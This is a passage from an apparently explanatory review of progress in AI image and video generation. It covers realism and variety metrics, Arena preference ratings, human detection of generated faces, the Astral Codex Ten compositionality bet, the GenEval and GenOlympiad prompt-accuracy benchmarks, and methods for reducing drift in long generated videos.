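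Variety matters because a model can make every picture more realistic by making fewer kinds of picture. Researchers measure realism as precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and variety as recall, the share of real pictures that the generator can match. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) reports that StyleGAN-XL has an FID of 1.86 and a recall of 0.467 on CIFAR-10, while the paper's own model has a worse FID, 3.97, and a much better recall, 0.773. The researchers designed their model for variety and chose the measure that rewards it, but the comparison shows that a model with a better FID can produce less variety.

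On ImageNet, variety has improved along with FID. In the common test, recall rose from 0.60 for SiT to 0.66 for REPA-E and 0.68 for the best 2026 model, while real photographs score 0.66. Complaints about too little variety come from people who use text prompts. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, ran the same prompt repeatedly through two widely used generators, SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of Flux.1, and got nearly the same picture each time. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, found a mechanism that limits variety in recent transformer-based models. The average of the model's internal features over the whole picture settles early in generation at almost the same value whatever the starting noise, which leaves little room for the composition to vary. Weakening that average in the early steps restored some variety with little loss of quality.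 Both teams changed only how an already trained model generates images, so the models could still produce at least some of the missing variety.

### What preference ratings can show

Most commercial generators never appear in ImageNet tables. The public ranks them by voting. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article on one such leaderboard, describes the procedure: *Image Generators in the Arena* has the organisers send one prompt to two randomly chosen models, and a visitor picks the picture that better reflects the prompt. The ratings therefore mix realism with prompt accuracy. They use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

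chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

If two models have the same Arena score, voters would be expected to choose each model's picture 50% of the time. The higher-scoring model's expected share rises to 64% with a gap of 100 points and 91% with a gap of 400. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which means voters would choose the new model's picture over the old one's about 61% of the time.

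In September 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1195 and 1189 points. GPT-Image-2, from April, had 1171, and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 had 1153. With a 42-point lead over the Grok model, the top version would be expected to win 56% of votes between the two. It costs about $211 per thousand images, compared with $60 for the Grok model.

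Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so the overall level can fall even while quality rises. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-Image-2 at 1339 around June 2026. The rating had fallen 168 points by September, but that does not mean the model got worse.

The rating gap between successive models was smaller in September than in June, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. In the June ratings, GPT-Image-2 led GPT-Image-1.5 by 74 points, which corresponds to winning 60% of votes. In September, the better version of GPT-Image-2.5 led GPT-Image-2 by 24 points, or 53% of votes. Each September rating has a margin of error of 9 points, and the two gaps come from different pools of models and votes. Also, once both pictures look like photographs, people vote on taste, so the gap narrows even if one model has improved in ways they don't notice. A leaderboard could use real photographs as a fixed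 reference by entering them as a contestant, as Yang and colleagues did on a small scale.

LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had collected 3.8 million votes on 37 models by December 2025, and the leader's rating of 1264 was accurate to within 7 points. These ratings measure how the models compared with one another that month. They don't measure how close any model's images were to photographs, and collecting more votes does little to fix that.

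### Whether people can tell generated faces from photographs

To test realism directly, researchers show people one picture at a time and ask whether it is real. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, which provides a fixed baseline that preference ratings lack. These tests usually use faces, and accuracy ranges from far below chance to well above it.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a large web experiment that used portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) draws on public data for the same two generators and gives human accuracy as 85.7% on real portraits and 84.7% on generated ones. People correctly identified 80.4% of ChatGPT's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen's. Around two-thirds of participants relied on a painting-like look. The best AI models did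 better than young adults, so the pictures contain traces that people miss.

Another experiment with ChatGPT faces, published in October 2025, had nearly the opposite result. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants called 80% of the generated faces real, but only 62% of the photographs. "Indistinguishable" isn't quite accurate, since people who saw no difference would have called both kinds real equally often. Participants responded to a difference, but took it as a sign that the generated faces were real. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* discusses a possible reason, which researchers proposed for GAN faces, that people find them more average and more familiar than real faces and mistake that for authenticity.

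Detection rates for pictures from the same company's product were 20% and 80%, so the choice of faces, prompts and participants evidently matters a great deal. Earlier results vary just as much. *What you see is not what you get anymore* lists a study in which 50,444 people identified 76% of synthetic photographs from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and another in which 3,002 people in several countries scored slightly below chance on images. It also lists a face experiment in which people scored 48.2% without training and 59% after learning about typical flaws.

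Nightingale and Farid published that face experiment in 2022, using StyleGAN2, a GAN that predates the 2021 leap. So models that could draw only faces were already fooling people before general-purpose generators existed, and some later systems made portraits that were easier to spot. Scores for detecting fake faces were close to their limit from the start of the period, so they are a poor test of progress since then. Tests using hands, crowds and street scenes would leave more room to measure improvement.

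Recent summaries of the research nevertheless suggest that detection is getting harder. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of how members of a Reddit forum work together to spot AI-generated media, reports that in earlier experiments accuracy often approached chance as generators improved. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a literature review, finds that detection gets harder as visible flaws disappear. The review cites an experiment by Bozkir and colleagues that could measure a trend because it tested people on images from both older and newer generators. Participants caught the older generators' images more often. But the newest generators tested were StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, so the experiment measured progress only up to 2020. Testing people on images made by DALL·E 2, GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5 from the same prompts, mixed with real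 photographs, would measure progress over the years in dispute.

### What a saturated FID leaves open

The argument that image quality has plateaued depends on the measures capturing what matters. FID on ImageNet, where lower is better, fails to do this once models score below real photographs. Voters rank the real pictures above the generated ones, and models with identical FID differ twofold when scored with other networks. FID was more informative when the differences in quality were large. In 2021 and 2022 its ranking of text-to-image models matched how their pictures looked, and later criticism does not overturn that.

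A flat FID would therefore not support the premise that outputs improve less each year. The six-space ratio gives some evidence of improvement, with a large gain between 2024 and 2025 under a single procedure. That gain rules out a plateau on this measure for those models. It doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the earliest models in the common test date from 2024, leaving no yearly gain from 2021 or 2022 to compare with the recent ones. Running Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 model and StyleGAN-XL through the same six networks would provide that baseline.

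## Prompt accuracy: objects, counts, lettering and edits

FID does not measure whether images match their prompts. If someone asks for a black cat on a white sofa and gets a photorealistic image of a white cat on a black sofa, the image is still wrong. Even the celebrated models of 2022 had poor prompt accuracy. Human judges have since scored models from four successive years on prompt accuracy, which allows a yearly comparison that the measures of realism lack.

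In a failure of attribute binding, the model attaches a property to the wrong object. It may swap the colours of a cat and a sofa, or let one of those colours spread to the wallpaper. Counts go wrong because a picture of six cows looks much like a picture of seven, and few captions give an exact number. The model tends to get spatial relations wrong when the requested arrangement is rarer than its opposite, such as a skateboard on top of a dog. Negation is difficult because captions seldom mention what a photograph lacks, so a request for a bicycle with no wheels mostly supplies the words "bicycle" and "wheels". Lettering is difficult because viewers notice a misplaced stroke in a word more readily than a misplaced leaf, and because the network that turns the prompt into numbers usually receives words in chunks, with no direct information about their spelling.

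### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would master such combinations within three years. Vitor thought DALL·E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that fixing this would take something close to general intelligence. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of the problem.

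Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available generator five prompts and make ten pictures for each:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
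- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

Alexander would win the bet if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. DALL·E 2 did not do this for any prompt. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, saying that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen did not generate images of people, so robots had replaced them. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked his professional labellers to check the images. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot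 did not look much like a farmer. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

Forecasters also expected a quick win. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast stood at 90%. But *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that neither model passed when Surge ran the test again in January 2024. DALL·E 3 got two prompts right. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer whom both sides had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

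The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is concerned with compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) objected that five prompts are far too few, that Alexander had picked the best of several models, and that ten tries per prompt made the test too easy. Ten tries do make a large difference. A generator that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and so would win this bet about 77% of the time.

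Marcus would have preferred Winoground, a test of 1,600 items in which paired captions use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while models at the time did little better than chance. But Winoground tests whether a model can match captions to pictures, which is a different skill from drawing them. In a reply that Marcus added to his essay, Alexander accepted some of the criticism about small samples but maintained that the pictures were "some evidence" of progress. He also denied that Google had manipulated him, since he had asked for the pictures himself.

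In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the word "master". The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, in one attempt giving the person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models.

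Alexander had already admitted part of this. His post ends with a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper with a specified headline and carrying a raven with a key. He compares the failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects models to overcome it by drawing in stages and checking each stage against the prompt.

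Training on the published prompts can't explain all of the improvement. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. To find out how general the improvement is, researchers need to test old and new models on hundreds of fresh prompts and mark the results the same way.

### How GenEval marks a picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, automated the marking. Their procedure has five steps:

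1. A program fills templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions. This gives 553 prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, one coloured object, two objects in a stated position, and two objects in different colours.
2. An object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognises, searches each picture for the requested objects. For counting prompts, the number of confident detections must match the number requested.
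3. For positions, the program compares the centres of the two boxes.
4. For colours, it cuts out each object, turns the background grey, and uses CLIP to find the colour word that fits best.
5. A picture passes only if everything is right. The overall score is the pass rate averaged over the six groups.

Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval against people's judgements of 1,200 images. Its verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. No generator they tested got more than 15% of the position prompts or 35% of the two-colour prompts right.

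### How the test drifted from human judgement

Two years later, Kamath, Chang and colleagues repeated the human check in *GenEval 2* (2025), with eight generators and 23,226 judgements. The original GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, was still within 3 points of the human score. Its score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, was 17.7 points below the human score.

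Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on a fixed collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It recognised a dining table in a picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one from Bagel, a 2025 model, for a bench. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on improving prompt accuracy, reports a similar problem. GenEval rejected 227 pictures made with the paper's method, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them to be correct. That check relied on an AI judge, and because it covered only rejected pictures, it can't show how many wrong pictures GenEval accepts.

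Kamath and colleagues then wrote 800 harder prompts with three to ten elements each (objects, numbers, attributes or relations). One asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". People marked every element in half of the prompts. The table shows results, in per cent, for some of the models with the prompts as originally written.

| Year | Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, single elements | GenEval 2, whole prompts |
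|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
| 2025 | Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the Gemini model, the automatic score rose by 31 points and the human score by 51, so the published automatic scores understated the improvement by two-fifths. They also put the Gemini model 6 points behind Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, although people rated the Gemini model slightly higher.

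The yearly gain on whole GenEval 2 prompts grew from 2 points to 10 and then 17. The early models in the table are open ones and may not have been the best of their years, but Qwen-Image is also open and scored 12.5 points higher than its 2024 counterpart. Progress on this measure therefore did not slow, at least up to 2025.

The gains on single elements were more mixed, at 12, 23 and 17 points. The two columns differ because errors compound across the elements of a prompt. If a model gets each element right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 61% of three-element prompts and 20% of ten-element prompts. At 95% per element, it would complete 60% of the ten-element prompts. Modest gains on single elements can therefore produce large gains on whole prompts. On the longest prompts, real models scored close to zero, which is worse than this calculation implies. The error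 rate on single elements also fell by a larger proportion each year, by 17%, 41% and 52%.

The remaining mistakes are concentrated in a few areas. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to one another only 60% of the time. The newest models were also weak at counting and at depicting verbs such as "chasing".

### Newer generators make worse training data

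Better GenEval scores have coincided with worse results in one practical use, making training pictures for image classifiers. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open generators from 2022 to 2025. Each generator made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category's name as the prompt. The researchers trained a standard classifier on each generator's 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs.

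| Source of training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% |

The oldest generator did best and the newest did worst, but the decline was not smooth. Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, reached only 30.5% (guessing would give 0.5%), and versions that developers had sped up by reducing the number of steps did especially badly. The older generators also did better when Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained networks to locate objects in photographs or trace their outlines.

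Their main explanation is a loss of variety. Given only a name, newer generators tend to draw a sharp subject in the centre of the frame, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly identified 97.9% of further Qwen-Image pictures, so the training had worked, but the training pictures covered too little of what real photographs look like.

Texture is another weakness. Classifiers that used only the shapes in a scene came much closer to the results from real photographs than classifiers that saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches. Compression into latent space damages fine detail, but it explains little of the overall drop in accuracy. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through Flux's autoencoder before training, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.6%.

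Longer prompts restored much of the missing variety, especially for generators that had done badly with bare names, but textures hardly improved. A language model wrote these prompts by describing each real photograph in two or three sentences.

These results show that newer open models vary their images less when the prompt leaves details open, which fits the complaints about near-identical pictures from text-prompted generators. They don't show that prompt accuracy has fallen, since a centred goldfish is a correct response to "goldfish". Adamkiewicz and colleagues didn't test the closed commercial models, so the decline in variety may not extend to them.

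### What a language model adds

In 2022, errors often came from the network that encoded the prompt. A reader commenting on Marcus's 2022 essay gave the likely reason. The mismatched captions in CLIP's training batches rarely contain the same words in a different order, so CLIP can do well while ignoring word order. A language model learns from text in which order matters. Imagen used one to encode its prompts and did better than DALL·E 2 on Alexander's scenes.

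Developers have since joined language models and image generators more closely. In some systems, a language model rewrites a short request as a detailed description before the image generator draws it. Others handle words and pictures together and can use the whole conversation as input. OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025 and offers the model to developers as GPT-Image-1. Google followed with Nano Banana.

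With earlier editing tools, a user typically painted over part of a picture and described what should fill the gap. Newer models can take the picture as part of their input, so attention can link the words "make her coat blue" to the region that shows the coat, and the user can continue with "now remove the hat". However, the model may redraw the entire picture, which can alter a face or background that the user didn't ask to change. A fair test of editing therefore has to check both that the model made the requested change and that everything else stayed the same. GenEval, GenEval 2 and GenOlympiad all start from text alone, so their rising scores are not evidence of better editing.

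Hu and colleagues provide direct evidence on lettering by scoring successive releases on GenOlympiad, their test of deliberately hard prompts. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a picture met every requirement. In the "rewritten" column, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol expanded each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture.

| Type of task | GPT-Image-1 (2025) | GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten | Nano Banana (2025) | Nano Banana Pro (2025) |
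|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 11.4 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 7.8 | 41.5 |
| Results the model must work out | 2.9 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 8.7 | 38.1 |
| Consistency across a picture | 2.6 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 1.3 | 24.4 |
| Requests that defy common sense | 7.0 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 5.9 | 27.8 |
| Circuits, music and other symbols | 10.5 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 7.6 | 25.6 |
| Quantities and measurements | 2.7 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 17.1 |
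| Space and perspective | 1.3 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Physical consistency | 5.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 10.5 |

The lettering tasks are much harder than rendering a legible shop sign. One requires a printed page with twelve rhyming lines, each ending in "-ation". OpenAI's score nearly tripled between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, and Google's rose fivefold between two models released in the same year. Stable Diffusion 3.5 large, an open model, scored zero. Closed and open models also differ in size and training data, so that comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the language model.

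The rewriting experiment does isolate it, because the image generator stayed the same. The lettering score doubled, probably because the language model could compose the twelve lines and the generator only had to copy them. Scores improved even more on tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, such as the dice with a set total, because a language model can choose the face of each die in advance. It couldn't help with perspective, where the difficulty lies in the drawing. The perspective score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, but a second score that allows partial credit barely changed, so the fall may be noise.

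How much prompt rewriting helps also depends on the quality of the language model that does it. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, barely changed GPT-Image-2.5's overall score, from 14.9 to 15.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 33.0. On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found that rewriting with GPT-4o nearly doubled Flux.1-dev's whole-prompt score, from 15.3% to 29.5%. It raised the Gemini model's score only from 31.0% to 32.3%, perhaps because Google's system already does something similar internally.

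### What still fails in 2026

GPT-Image-2 met every requirement in 74.6% of tasks on GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects. The much harder GenOlympiad prompts are therefore useful mainly for showing where image generators fail. No generator working from the original GenOlympiad prompts reached 20% on quantities, perspective, physical consistency or world knowledge. Typical tasks require 35 objects, a drawing in three-point perspective, water jets that land at different distances because they start at different heights, or clocks that show the correct time difference between two countries.

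Progress has been uneven. Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, the score for perspective rose by 17 points and the score for world knowledge by only 3. Google's Nano Banana 2, from 2026, scored 12.4% overall, about half the score of the earlier Nano Banana Pro, although it belongs to the company's faster and cheaper line.

The grading seems reliable enough to support these comparisons. The grading program first checks simple requirements, then draws boxes and lines on the picture as evidence for the hard ones. Hu and colleagues found 95.3% agreement between its answers and those of human annotators on 365 questions. They left out pictures in which the program couldn't locate the evidence. This happened more often with weaker models, so the test may score older releases too highly and understate the gains since.

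So far these results support Marcus's prediction about 2027, since the best generators fail on most of the 801 prompts, which provides many counterexamples. The results fit less well with his explanation that the cause is a limit inherent in language models, because adding a stronger language model more than doubled the score.

Scenes with several distinct people combine many of the difficulties, because the model has to give each person the right face, clothes, pose and position. A scene of five people with four details each has twenty details. If the model got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole scene right only 36% of the time. GenOlympiad has no separate score for group scenes. The nearest category is consistency across a picture, which includes comics whose characters must keep the same hats, clothes and rings from panel to panel. Nano Banana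 Pro, the best image generator in that category, failed more than three-quarters of its tasks.

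## Temporal consistency in video

Image generators still struggle to keep a comic character's hat and rings the same from panel to panel. A video generator has far more panels to keep straight. One minute at 16 frames per second is 960 pictures, and viewers notice if a coat changes colour in any of them. Temporal consistency comes in four grades:

- no flicker: neighbouring frames agree, so textures don't shimmer and edges don't jump
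- stable identity: a person or object that stays in view looks the same at the end of a shot as at the start
- survival while hidden: an object that passes behind a screen or leaves the picture comes back as the same object, in the right place
- continuity across shots: after a cut, the same actor wears the same coat in the same room, although the camera angle is new

Flicker is visible in two neighbouring frames, but an object's disappearance is noticeable only when the camera returns to where the object was, perhaps 20 seconds later. Five-second clips are too short to reveal that error, so much of the recent research is about making longer videos that stay consistent.

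### Why long videos are expensive

A video model usually starts by compressing the clip with an autoencoder, as an image model does, but the video autoencoder also compresses along the time axis, so one compressed frame stands for several real ones. The model then cuts the compressed clip into small pieces, each covering a patch of the picture for a short stretch of time. At every denoising step, a transformer compares each piece with every other piece, so a person's coat can look the same in the last frame as in the first.

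Suppose five seconds of video are split into 10,000 pieces. The transformer makes 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, comparisons. Sixty seconds of video have 120,000 pieces and require 14.4 billion comparisons, which is 144 times as many for a video 12 times as long. Other parts of the network do only 12 times as much work, so the total computation rises by between 12 and 144 times.

Real models can use even more pieces. *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) gives a figure of about 1,560 pieces for one compressed frame of 480-line video, so seven compressed frames exceed 10,000. Developers have therefore mostly trained on short clips. Wan2.1, an open model that many researchers build on, generates five seconds at a time.

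### How drift builds up

To get past this limit, many systems generate a long video in chunks. The model makes the first few seconds, takes its own latest frames as input, makes the next few seconds, and repeats.

Drift, the build-up of errors in models that generate video from their own earlier frames, comes from how these models are trained. In the standard procedure, teacher forcing, the model learns to predict what comes next from clean frames of a real video. In use, it receives its own earlier frames, which contain small faults of a kind absent from its training. Because it has not learned to correct these faults, it continues them as if they were part of the scene and adds new ones.

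If each five-second chunk of a video is 3% more saturated than the one before, nobody will notice the change between chunks, but the twelfth chunk, at the end of a minute, will be 38% more saturated than the first. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows saturation building up this way in videos from CausVid, an earlier fast generator.

Giving a model more memory solves only part of the problem. Zhang and Agrawala distinguish drifting from forgetting, in which the model loses track of what it showed earlier, such as what people were wearing. A model that relies more heavily on its past frames forgets less but copies more of their mistakes.

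### Training on imperfect frames

One remedy, described in the 2024 conference paper *Diffusion Forcing* by Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues, is to give each frame of a training video its own random noise level. An ordinary video diffusion model gives all frames the same level. The network therefore learns to predict a frame from neighbours that may be clean, slightly noisy or almost unreadable. When it generates a long video, the program labels the earlier frames as slightly noisy, so the network relies less on their details.

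Chen and colleagues tried this on recordings of the game Minecraft and of walks through computer-generated mazes. Their model stayed stable for about 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of its training clips, while two models with the same network but different training methods quickly became unstable. The main evidence is a set of sample videos rather than a score, and the network was small and the scenes were simple.

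Self Forcing removes the mismatch more directly, by having the model practise on its own output. Training goes through four steps:

1. The model generates a chunk of video from a prompt.
2. It generates the next chunk from the one it has just made, faults included, and continues to the end of the clip.
3. The training program judges the complete clip and works out how to bring the model's clips statistically closer to real videos.
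4. It adjusts the network and starts again with another prompt.

Doing this with an ordinary diffusion model would take too much memory. Huang and colleagues used a version that needs only four denoising steps, and updated it through one randomly chosen step at a time.

They also ran a comparison that isolates drift. Each method generated five-second clips both three compressed frames at a time and one at a time. Generating one frame at a time involves more hand-offs, so errors have more chances to build up. The scores come from VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality and prompt accuracy, and higher scores are better.

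| Training method | Denoising steps | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 50 | 83.58 | 80.34 | 3.24 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 50 | 82.95 | 77.24 | 5.71 |
| Teacher forcing | 4 | 82.32 | 78.12 | 4.20 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 4 | 82.76 | 80.56 | 2.20 |
| Self Forcing | 4 | 84.31 | 84.26 | 0.05 |

Self Forcing lost almost nothing from the extra hand-offs. The three four-step rows are the fairest comparison, because those models also shared a training objective. Among them, Diffusion Forcing roughly halved the loss from hand-offs, but it increased that loss in the 50-step version. Its success in Minecraft therefore did not carry over reliably to a larger model and more varied scenes. Huang and colleagues were testing their own method, Self Forcing, against rivals, but they also report that people preferred its videos to those of Wan2.1,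 the slower model they built it from.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines when a video runs well beyond the training length. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colour shifts and blur persist even in models trained on their own output, so the mismatch between training and use can't be the only cause of drift. Training clips also remain short. *LongTake* (2026) trained its model on generated five-second clips, then tested it at 30 and 60 seconds.

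### Compressing the past and searching it

Zhang and Agrawala's system, FramePack, makes old frames smaller instead of dropping them. In its simplest form, the latest frame keeps all of its 1,560 pieces, the one before it gets half as many, the one before that a quarter, and so on. If λ is the shrinking factor, the space for the whole past is

1,560 × (1 + 1/λ + 1/λ² + …) = 1,560 × λ/(λ − 1)

With λ = 2, this comes to at most 3,120 pieces, however long the video runs, so the computation needed for the next frame stops growing. However, older frames lose detail, and the frame ten before the latest one has only one or two pieces left. FramePack can also shrink older frames more gradually, and it can keep one old frame at full size, such as a photograph the user supplied as the opening image.

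Zhang, Cai and colleagues, the larger team behind the later version, claim on their project page that a laptop with 6 GB of graphics memory can generate thousands of frames with a 13-billion-parameter model. They report a speed of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per frame on a much stronger desktop card. At that speed, a one-minute video at 30 frames per second would take 45 to 75 minutes to generate.

Older frames are sometimes more useful than recent ones. If the camera turns from a stove to a window and back, the most useful frames are the old ones showing the stove. The conference version, *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025), therefore also describes an option to rank past frames by how similar their content is and give the most relevant ones more space.

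Retrieval takes this further by keeping an archive of past frames, or of the network's internal record of them. The system searches the archive before making each chunk and passes on only the best matches. *LayerRecall* (2026), for example, selects memories according to the current state of the generation. Retrieval can bring back the stove without making the model process everything in between, but selecting a faulty frame also brings back its fault.

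*MilliVid* (2026) gives some evidence that better memory can make long videos more consistent. Its model stores earlier frames at several levels of compression. On videos of up to 768 frames, *MilliVid* reports visual quality similar to FramePack's and clearly better long-range consistency. The paper describes the test dataset as ideal for measuring such consistency, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary footage.

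### Deciding the ending first

Drift occurs only when each chunk of video depends on the one before. FramePack can avoid this by generating the end of a video together with its beginning and then filling the gap, so that each new section leads towards a good-quality frame. Another version works backwards from the end towards the user's opening picture, which has no generation errors.

Zhang and Agrawala measured drift as the difference in a quality score between the first 15% and the last 15% of a 30-second video. With one compression schedule, drift in clarity was 3.18 points when the video was generated in the normal order, 2.72 when the ending was generated first, and 2.35 when the video was generated backwards. Preference ratings were 1080 for the normal order, 1144 for ending first, and 1225 for backwards, which means people would choose the backward version over the normal one about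 70% of the time. Changing the compression schedule made little difference, so the reduction in drift came mostly from the order of generation.

They also built simplified versions of rival methods on the same base model:

| Method | Drift in clarity | Similarity of faces | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting from the last frame each time | 9.51 | 73.06 | 1016 |
| Looking only at past frames, as in CausVid | 7.45 | 75.32 | 1087 |
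| Stronger reliance on past frames | 7.35 | 83.42 | 1151 |
| Noisy past frames, as in Diffusion Forcing | 4.35 | 77.92 | 1146 |
| A fixed reference picture | 2.85 | 79.52 | 1172 |
| FramePack, working backwards | 2.25 | 82.11 | 1221 |

The middle rows show the trade-off between forgetting and drifting. Relying more on past frames gave the most stable faces but let clarity drift by more than 7 points, while adding noise to past frames reduced the drift but made faces less stable. FramePack had the least drift and nearly the most stable faces. Its inventors, Zhang and Agrawala, tested their own versions of other people's methods, so the original systems might do better. They also write that a single future frame eliminates drift, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Some difference between start and end is normal because real videos change too, but their tables don't show how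 much.

Working towards a known ending suits edited films, where planning can extend to the whole story, but not live video, where the next event depends on what a viewer does. A planning system might write a shot list, make reference pictures of the characters and rooms, render each shot from those references, and redo the shots that don't match. Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, from September 2026, presents a system of broadly this kind, with several AI agents dividing the work. Google claims it overcomes identity drift and the cascading failures of pipelines that run straight from one step to the next. No independent test supports that claim, and planning can't repair errors within a shot. If the video model changes a face halfway through, the system has to detect the change and render the shot again.

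### What 99% reliability means over a minute

If a model has a 99% chance of getting through any given second without a visible consistency error, it has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of getting through a full minute without one. At 99.9% per second, the chance is 94%.

A tenfold drop in the error rate is easy to miss in five-second clips, where it raises the success rate only from 95.1% to 99.5%. But it also raises the length at which half of all videos succeed from 69 seconds to 693. Progress could therefore appear to plateau on a test of short clips while the usable length of videos grows tenfold.

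The calculation assumes that every second carries the same risk and that seconds are independent. Drift violates this assumption because errors become more likely as the video goes on. If the risk of failure is 1% per second for the first ten seconds and 3% after that, the chance of a clean minute falls to 20%. Differences in prompt difficulty raise the chance instead. If the model never fails on half the prompts and has a 2% risk per second on the other half, the average risk is still 1%, but 65% of the one-minute videos succeed. Measurements on short clips therefore can't reliably predict results for long ones.

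Independence between seconds also explains why many creators prefer short shots. If each second has a 99% chance of success, a one-minute take needs 1.8 attempts on average, or 110 seconds of generated video. Twelve five-second shots need 12.6 attempts in total, or 63 seconds, because the creator can throw away one bad shot and keep the rest. The saving is real only if the twelve shots match one another, which the calculation does not account for.

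### Clip length from 2022 to 2026

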